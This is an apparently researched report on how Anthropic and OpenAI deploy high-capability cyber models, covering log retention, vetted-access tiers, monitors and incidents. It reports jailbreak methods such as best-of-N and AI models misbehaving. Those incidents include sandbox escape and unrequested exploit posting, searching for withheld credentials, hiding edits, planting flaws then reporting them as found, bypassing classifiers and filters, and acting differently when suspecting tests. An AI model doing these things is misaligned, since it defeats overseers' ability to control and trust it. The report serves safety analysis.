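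Plain zero retention doesn't change how the model and the classifier treat the first request. Anthropic says its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers with its temporary exemption, and OpenAI's systems also check every request. But the developer then discards the text. Software usually resends the earlier messages with each new one, so a classifier can still follow a single conversation. When the thief starts a new conversation, though, the classifier has no earlier messages to compare it with.

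When the customer holds the logs, the comparison is possible again. The automated system finds the three requests in the payments company's own storage and raises an alert, and the company's security team can see that the engineer never wrote them.

| Safety step | Standard account | Plain zero retention | Customer-held logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | Works | Works | Works |
| Trained refusals | Work | Work | Work |
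| Classifiers | Work | Work on one request or conversation at a time | Work |
| Monitoring of use | Automated across requests, with some human review | Mostly lost | Automated across requests; the customer reads the text |
| Usage policy | Developer can look for breaches | Developer sees only breaches that a classifier catches | Developer depends on alerts and on the customer |
| Response to incidents | Developer can suspend and investigate | Developer can suspend but has little to investigate | Developer can suspend but must ask for the text |
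| Published reports and outside tests | Can cover the model and its misuse | Can cover the model, but little of its misuse | Can cover misuse if the customer shares it |

How much plain zero retention weakens misuse detection depends on the kind of attack. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that judges each attempt alone cannot detect that they all came from the same person.

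But the developer might not need the text to see that. About 297 of those attempts would fail, and a count of blocked requests would make the account stand out. OpenAI's terms exclude the customer's content from the abuse logs but list classifier results separately, as metadata, so OpenAI may still be able to count the blocks. The patient thief is harder to catch because none of the three requests triggered a block, so the developer would have to recognise a pattern in text it no longer has.

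The same gap affects misaligned models. OpenAI's example is an AI agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. A classifier might not flag any single action unless its input also included the user's instruction.

### Confidentiality against oversight

Businesses have practical reasons for refusing to leave text with a developer. According to Anthropic, customers in regulated industries told it that strict rules govern who may see legally privileged material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Their own reviewers, unlike Anthropic's, already have the training and clearance to review it. A bank that adds a new company to store its data must also notify its customers and update contracts. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Munish Kumar Sharma, chief information security officer at Wells Fargo,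 which Anthropic consulted, welcomed an arrangement in which the logs stay in the bank's own environment and under its own keys while Anthropic runs the detection.

These endorsements appear in a product announcement, so they don't show what dissatisfied customers think. The underlying complaint is still believable, because banks and hospitals had these duties long before frontier models existed, and a central store of their prompts would be an attractive target for thieves.

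Anthropic argues against plain zero retention on the grounds that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts. It says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse in recent months, including cases where someone stole an enterprise customer's login. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its retention rule, but OpenAI, which was competing against that rule, agreed that some serious risks can be seen only across several interactions.

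The temporary exemption is awkward for Anthropic because, if detection requires stored data, as the company argued in June and September, eligible customers have been using Fable models without a protection that Anthropic considers necessary. Anthropic limits the exemption to internal business applications and can withdraw it, which lowers the risk from strangers but does little about a stolen login or a dishonest employee. The exemption was still in force in late November and by then also covered Fable 5.2.

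Customer-held logs are a real improvement on discarded ones, mainly because they suit the most likely kind of abuse. If someone steals a bank's login, the bank will want to act on an alert. The logs are much less useful if the customer itself is responsible for the misuse. Stix and colleagues' concern about oversight of privileged groups applies here, because the alert goes to the group's own managers. A company whose executives had ordered the misuse could ignore the alert, and might delete the evidence, since it controls the storage. OpenAI's category-and-severity signal gives the developer at least some reason to ask questions or suspend the account, though the developer may have to decide without reading anything the customer wrote.

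## Claude Mythos: partners first, then two levels of safeguards

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. It offered the model to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The Fable and Mythos models that Anthropic placed under its 30-day retention rule in June came later.

Anthropic held the model back mainly because of its skill at breaking into software. Anthropic's launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Of the flaws Anthropic described in detail, the model found nearly all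 without human guidance, and it often wrote the code to exploit them as well.

### Who took part and on what terms

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners could search their own code and open-source software for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage trial attacks on systems they wanted to protect. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work, and Anthropic's ordinary usage policy still applied.

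Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent and $125 for every million they received. They could use the model directly through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and it published a first report after 45 days.

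Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities eventually. Vetting that many individually would be very hard, and a programme of that size would be very different from the one Anthropic started with about 50 partners.

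### Tests before internal use and before wider access

Anthropic's employees were the first large group to use the model. Previously, the company let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training looked acceptable. This time it added a 24-hour review, because it worried that a misaligned model might do damage inside the company's systems.

During the review, only a small testing group could use the model. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick checks. They looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, replayed a week of real coding requests from employees, and tried to get the model to steal its own parameters. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a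 monitor noticing, and it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. Research leaders approved wider internal use, which began on 24 February.

Anthropic admits in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that the review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when employees used the model for long tasks. One day was too short for many such sessions, and restricting the model to a few testers limited the variety of work it did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important and overlooked detail. That seems fair, since most rules don't require a developer to check a model before its own staff use it, but the review was much weaker than the tests that followed.

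Those later tests included a main alignment test of 2,300 sessions, in which a second model played users and set traps and a third graded the results. Anthropic chose to meet its standard for a full public release, although a limited release makes many kinds of misuse less likely. Biologists and chemists tried to get dangerous help from a version without safeguards. That version was earlier than the one partners received, and Anthropic relied on automated test scores to show that the two had comparable abilities.

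METR, Epoch AI (a research institute that tracks AI progress) and government bodies including the UK AI Security Institute tested the model before release. One outside group found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But the network had weak defences, and the model failed in a simulation of industrial control systems. It also failed to find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox, a sealed-off computer in which developers run untrusted programs.

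It is less clear how much of this work came before the first outside use. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and some outside pilot users had received the earlier versions that caused Anthropic's worst incidents. Those pilot users reported no serious problems of this kind. Outsiders could not check any of this until Anthropic published the system card on launch day.

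### What the model did without permission

Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date by a wide margin, and also the one that probably poses the greatest risk from misalignment. Both can be true because a more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong, and people who trust it give it more power and watch it less.

Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox and send the researcher a message. The model built an exploit that gave it broad internet access, escaped, and sent the message. It then posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites, which it had not been asked to do. In other cases, earlier versions searched a computer's memory for passwords and access keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. One version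 edited files it had no permission to edit and then made sure the changes would not appear in the project's history.

The incident type most relevant to Glasswing received little space. When asked to find security flaws, earlier versions of the model occasionally inserted flaws into the code and then reported them as if they had already been there. This happened only inside sandboxes. Anthropic's monitoring found such clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than two in a million answers, and found no clear case in the final version. A partner that lets the model change code as well as inspect it still has good reason to compare the code before and after.

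These low rates depend on how much the monitoring catches. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the monitoring, and the company corrected the document three days later to make clear that its testers had attacked one key component of the system, not the whole. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Anthropic also found internal signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test. The company thinks this is low enough for the tests to be informative overall. Behaviour in the other 71% is certainly evidence, but the model may have behaved well in some of the 29% only because it suspected a test.

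Anthropic believes the incidents came from reckless attempts to finish a task, not from a hidden goal, and argues that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined how reliable that assessment was. It argued in a post that such assessments are not yet critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. This is reassuring about Mythos Preview, but it doesn't support using the same methods on much stronger models, where Anthropic warns they could easily be inadequate.

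The company advised partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. It left each partner to decide which of its systems were too important to risk.

### What the safety framework required

Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision to withhold the model from the public "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, the company assessed four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and AI that dramatically speeds up research. It judged catastrophic risk to be low overall, and expected the risk from new biological weapons to stay low even if everyone could use the model. The four did not include cyberattacks, which were the main reason for the restriction.

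The policy did require Anthropic to explain publicly how a newly released and significantly more capable model changed its latest Risk Report. Anthropic applied this requirement to the partner release and published the explanation. It rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also concluded that Mythos Preview could not yet compress two years of AI progress into one. It was less confident of this than for any earlier model, partly because many of the tests had become too easy for it.

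The timing can reasonably be criticized, because Mythos Preview went into wide internal use on the day the new policy took effect, but the most capable model in the accompanying Risk Report was the older Claude Opus 4.6. Under the policy, the report should cover internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of public models. Mythos may well have met that test, but Anthropic had little experience with the model in use at that point.

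Anthropic was more cautious in this case than its framework required, so it can lift the restriction without breaking the framework. An outsider reading the published rules would have had no reason to expect this caution, and the rules do not guarantee that it will happen again.

Partners also got looser cyber safeguards than the public would have. Anthropic used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to watch for three kinds of request:

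- Prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm, for which there is almost never a good reason.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing an exploit, which defenders sometimes need.
- Ordinary dual uses, such as searching for flaws, which are usually harmless.

The probes recorded these requests but did not block them, even in the first category. Anthropic explained that the users were trusted defenders. Classifiers against biological weapons were still in place, and partners needed separate approval for an exemption. But Anthropic ran its bug bounty for those classifiers on public models, so participants did not test the system that partners used.

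### What partners found

In a 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

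The total of 10,000 is based on the partners' reports, and Anthropic could not publish most of the details without helping attackers. Anthropic's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects is easier to judge because six outside security firms checked most of the sample.

| Open-source flaws, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
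| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws since fixed | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, a very good rate for automated bug-hunting. The model's severity ratings were less reliable, since only 62% of the flaws it rated high or critical were actually that severe.

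The last two rows matter more for the argument that limited access gives defenders time. Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Some of those reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed fixes that maintainers made quietly, but several maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a wider count of 1,596 flaws disclosed and 97 fixed. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and defenders would then lose their head start on any flaw still unfixed.

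Anthropic also had a list of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers, and that list would be extremely valuable to a thief.

### A reported leak through a contractor

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds, citing Bloomberg, that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location using information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

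Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, but did not confirm that the access had occurred. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company had found no evidence of effects on its core systems.

If Bloomberg's account is right, careful vetting of Glasswing partners would not have helped, because the group came in through a contractor. Monitoring did not keep the group out either, since it reportedly still had access two weeks later. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His conclusion that China must already have broken in is a guess.

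### US agencies and the Pentagon's exclusion

The Pentagon moved to cut Anthropic off in February and designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that bars a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House and Anthropic were nevertheless discussing the use of Mythos Preview within the federal government. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two unnamed sources saying that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was already using it.

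Reuters could not immediately verify Axios's report that the NSA was using Mythos, and neither Anthropic nor the two government bodies responded to its questions at the time (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation* (Curry, 2026) adds that the agency was using the model to search its own systems for flaws. *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos a National Security Moment*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, mentions tests on Microsoft software and says the White House had halted a wider rollout, but it is weak evidence for either claim.

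Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but that Mythos was a "separate national security moment". Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* reports his explanation that the model was particularly good at finding and patching flaws, so the whole government had to strengthen its networks. According to MeriTalk, he later repeated at a conference that the Pentagon would not use Anthropic as a vendor.

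Michael's distinction makes some sense. An agency can use a product to search its networks for flaws even if it would not want to depend on that product in a war, and an enemy with a similar model could look for the same flaws regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with a supplier. But a list of the NSA's own weaknesses is among the most sensitive things a software supplier could see, so giving this job to Anthropic's model is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company is a threat to the supply chain.

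It is unclear which safeguards applied to the NSA. If it joined on the usual Glasswing terms, it could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic's probes would record suspicious requests without blocking them. The agency also spies on foreign networks, and the same flaws are useful for that, but the reports describe only defensive work. Neither side has said publicly whether Anthropic could read the NSA's requests, which is the more important question for oversight.

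### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no company yet had the safeguards it needed for a general release. A week later it released a model of this class to the public. The safeguards were presumably close to ready on 2 June, but outsiders had very little time to examine the change.

In a single system card, Anthropic (2026) described the release as two configurations of one new model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked or limited its answers in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), only Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for versions 5.1 and 5.2.

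Organisations now qualify for Mythos through one of two programmes. Security teams apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which since 6 October has had three tiers for different kinds of work. Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. Life sciences researchers apply to a separate verification programme. Anthropic vets applicants to both. The cyber programme also covers Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so approved security teams can get versions of these publicly available models with looser safeguards.

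Anthropic says cyber customers get "reduced blocking classifiers", which suggests that some blocking may remain. Under the plan it set out in April, public models with strong cyber skills would block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, high-risk dual uses such as writing exploits. A verified tester who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious would therefore run into the public version's safeguards.

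For other work, the difference can be very small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened.

Because Mythos and Fable share an underlying model, Anthropic can also fix faults in Mythos that Fable's users find. Partners using Mythos Preview had no such help because it had no public counterpart. But public users are much less useful for finding faults in the kinds of work that Fable blocks, because they never see the model do that work.

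When fewer requests are blocked, preventing misuse depends more on the model's own refusals. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model cooperates with misuse, and accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify, somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Somebody who steals a verified customer's login and claims to be running an approved security test would therefore face fewer blocks and a model somewhat more likely to accept the claim. During internal use, Anthropic also found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In Anthropic's overall alignment tests, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5.

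Monitoring is the main remaining protection. Mythos models are subject to the same 30-day retention rule as Fable, with a similar temporary exemption. Until customer-held logs are available, eligible Cyber Verification Program customers who already have zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2. These customers can therefore use the version with the least blocking while Anthropic stores no record of their prompts.

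### The suspension in June

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The department used export controls, which restrict who may receive or use a technology. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) attributes the order to national security concerns about the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026) links it to a jailbreak.

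Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* confirms. The order did not require the company to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic said in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

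Restricted customers therefore lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else, even though Anthropic had vetted them. A developer can vet a bank without learning the citizenship of each of its engineers. Mitchell reports that the government separately approved early access for a group of US organisations, so some of these customers regained the model before the public regained Fable 5. The early approval did not help Glasswing partners in other countries, including the power grids and hospitals that Anthropic had added to the programme only ten days before the order. The order named Mythos 5 but not the older Mythos Preview, so some partners may have been able to use the older model in the meantime.

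## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's access for vetted cyber defenders

OpenAI also gives approved security teams looser safeguards than the public gets. On 5 February 2026, it publicly released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Its programme for security teams began the same day, when OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a trial of the looser safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking precautions anyway.

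At first, individuals could pass an automated identity check to reduce interruptions to their security work, and a few organisations got more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added more tiers and offered users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for security work. It refused less often than the standard GPT-5.4 and could analyse compiled programs without their source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that the programme was growing from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

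OpenAI launched Daybreak, the current form of the programme, in May. On 10 August it added two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*, 2026).

### What Daybreak checks, relaxes and records

Individuals can apply for Blue if they are adults with a paid plan. OpenAI verifies their identity and, since 1 October, has required a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. Passwords and emailed codes no longer work for signing in to these accounts. This is a good defence against stolen logins, but organisations follow separate requirements, which for the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, include a list of approved internet addresses.

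Organisations describe their security work and the account they want to use. OpenAI considers who they are, what they intend to do and whether they could improve security more widely. Red requires separate approval and is generally open only to organisations. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, but the published rules do not describe OpenAI checking each target. A dishonest employee of an approved company could therefore falsely claim to have permission, and OpenAI would have to detect the misuse from the requests themselves.

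Blue relaxes refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Red also relaxes them for writing exploits and staging trial attacks. Approval takes effect only once an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. Users of the Codex app, OpenAI's programming tool, must also turn it on before making a request.

Ordinary Daybreak customers may not pass their access on to others or build it into products, but partners in a separate programme may. OpenAI helps these partners design safeguards for products that contain its cyber models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* counted 16 security vendors among the partners announced in August.

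OpenAI says the Daybreak programme does not include zero data retention by default, so OpenAI presumably keeps its ordinary abuse logs. Customers can obtain zero retention separately, but those who do must set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's replacement for stored logs, to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

In April, according to Botcrawl, a weak source, OpenAI warned that it might limit permissive models where it could see little of how they were used, such as under zero data retention or on another company's platform. By November, however, customers could use both Daybreak tiers through Amazon Bedrock, though only with models from the GPT-5.6 generation. OpenAI's overview of the programme does not explain who keeps the logs on Bedrock.

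### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still unreleased. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, including isolated test environments and restricted network access.

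OpenAI was already slowing down because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test that summer. Astra was not involved. Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not previously monitored all training and other internal runs that used tools.

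Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. An hour is short compared with the time Astra needed to build a difficult exploit in later tests, but a model could copy or delete a lot of data in that time.

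Those tests led OpenAI to designate Astra as Critical on 1 September. Its experts gave the model source code, ordinary research tools and a goal, but could not offer hints. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. It took 29 hours to break out of a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release.

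In tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical rating therefore seems to rest mainly on OpenAI's own tests, and the company could have used Irregular's results to argue for a lower rating.

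### Whether the safeguards met the framework's demands

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt in development until a Critical standard exists. It also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development and after release. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

OpenAI only partly halted development in August. Work that met the new requirements continued, and on 28 August the company restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. It could reasonably argue that the halt applies only once a model has been found to be Critical, and that the new requirements were in place by then. An outsider cannot easily check the second point, because *Path to Astra* cites neither a revised framework nor a published Critical standard.

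The post states that safeguards must prevent malicious users from carrying out the attacks that define the Critical level, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without permission. It sets no pass mark for either goal.

On the main measure of misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get past a model's training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test without classifiers, so the complete system should do better. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. But half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise that model's attacks.

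Four private firms also attacked the safeguards. They could see which layer had blocked them, an advantage ordinary attackers lack, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

OpenAI tested for misalignment with a scenario based on the Hugging Face break-in. It gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier target, which they were not supposed to attack, in the surrounding system. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. In another test, models encountered barriers such as a message denying access, and Sol tried to get around them in 64% of cases, compared with 19% for Astra.

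Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasise that a lack of failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. When OpenAI reran tens of thousands of its employees' programming tasks with different models, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 8.83% of these tasks, compared with 2.56% for Sol, so some of the improvement could come from Astra behaving better when it suspects it is being observed.

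Monitoring is also less dependable with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. It sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI notes that this mostly shows what Astra can do under instruction, and that in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules.

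Together, the results are good evidence that Astra is safer than Sol in the situations OpenAI tested, but much weaker evidence that the remaining risk is low enough for a model with Astra's abilities. OpenAI made that judgment in an internal Safeguards Report and published only a summary. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on the report, and company leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient.

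### The public version and the looser one

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The system card describes a start with "a limited set of organizations and full production cyber safeguards", so the first customers did not automatically get looser safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers, whom *Path to Astra* does not name, would be able to use Astra for advanced cyber work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue customers later.

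In late November, OpenAI still offered Astra with fewer refusals only to Red customers, though it said it was working on extending this to Blue customers. The system card already gives results for Astra with Blue access. On tasks that required a working exploit to prove that a flaw was real, standard Astra completed 2.4% and Astra with Blue access completed 92%. For trial attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

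The table draws on the system card and the Daybreak rules to compare the public version with the looser one. The September testers may have had different terms.

| Safety step | Public Astra | Astra with fewer cyber refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | Full set of capability and alignment tests | Apparently the same model, with added tests of how much security work it completes |
| Trained refusals | Standard, and stricter for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk | Looser for approved security work |
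| Classifiers | Block prohibited requests and some that defenders might need | Let more defensive requests through but still block the most dangerous |
| Monitoring of use | Checks for misuse and for unauthorised actions by the model | Still applies |
| Usage policy | OpenAI's general rules | Also limited to internal work on systems the customer may test |
| Response to incidents | OpenAI can pause tasks and restrict or ban accounts | Same powers, over customers it has vetted |
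| Published reports and outside tests | System card, outside capability tests and attacks on the safeguards | Some results in the same card, but less detail on outside tests of the looser settings |

The two versions appear to be one model with different settings, because customers switch Daybreak on and off without changing models. This largely avoids a problem raised by OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was that tests done before the retraining no longer applied.

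The looser version also keeps more protection than Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, whose cyber probes logged even prohibited requests without blocking them. On a separate test of advanced cyber requests, Astra with Blue access fully completed only 3.5%. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Blue does not enable attacks outside its purpose. The figure is weak evidence about the customers who had looser access to Astra in November, because Red permits more.

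Both versions rely on a new monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. The monitor runs while Astra works, so harm may occur before it intervenes. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that users may be able to review a paused action and continue in ChatGPT and Codex, while tasks that software sends directly to OpenAI stop.

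The monitor's coverage has gaps. The safety overview says OpenAI added it to all external use of Astra with tools, but the system card excludes Chat Completions, an older programming interface where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests through the newer interface also lack an identifier linking them to earlier ones. The monitor can flag these requests but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

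### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

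Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Customers also use inference, which means running a trained model, so OpenAI's wording could have covered them. The company's product launches suggest that it did not cut off customers of the released Astra, or at least not for long. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents powered by GPT-6 Astra that have their own cloud computers and browsers and keep working without constant instructions. The agents would have been little use if Astra could not use tools.

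It is unclear whether the pause affected any businesses or government agencies with early access to unreleased models. Some may have had such access, since CyberScoop describes Daybreak as providing unreleased models to private organisations and governments. It is also unclear whether any outside customer had GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI shelved it, or whether the pause affected the Pentagon, which has a separate contract with OpenAI.

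By late November, OpenAI listed GPT-6.2 Astra among the models available with standard safeguards, but not GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the same list, Blue customers could get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from September, but not on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol or any version of Astra. A security team without Red approval therefore had to choose between a newer model with standard safeguards and an older one that would help with more of its work.

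## Claude Gov on classified networks

Claude Gov is a family of models that Anthropic built for US national security agencies. Anthropic supplies a finished model, and an agency or its contractor runs it on a closed network, where Anthropic cannot access it and does not see how it is used. By contrast, security teams with special access to Astra or Mythos send their requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Much of the public evidence about Claude Gov's deployment comes from Anthropic's lawsuits over its designation as a supply chain risk, because both sides had to explain to judges how the model works in practice.

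### From the first exceptions to the Pentagon agreement

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's ordinary usage policy prohibited some of their work, so the company introduced exceptions for government agencies that year. Agencies could also get the commercial models Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

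In November 2024, Anthropic formed a partnership with Amazon and Palantir, which makes data analysis software for armed forces and intelligence services. The partnership put Claude on a Palantir platform that could handle information classified up to the secret level. Scientific American reports that, by public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to run inside classified systems. Anthropic claims it was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks.

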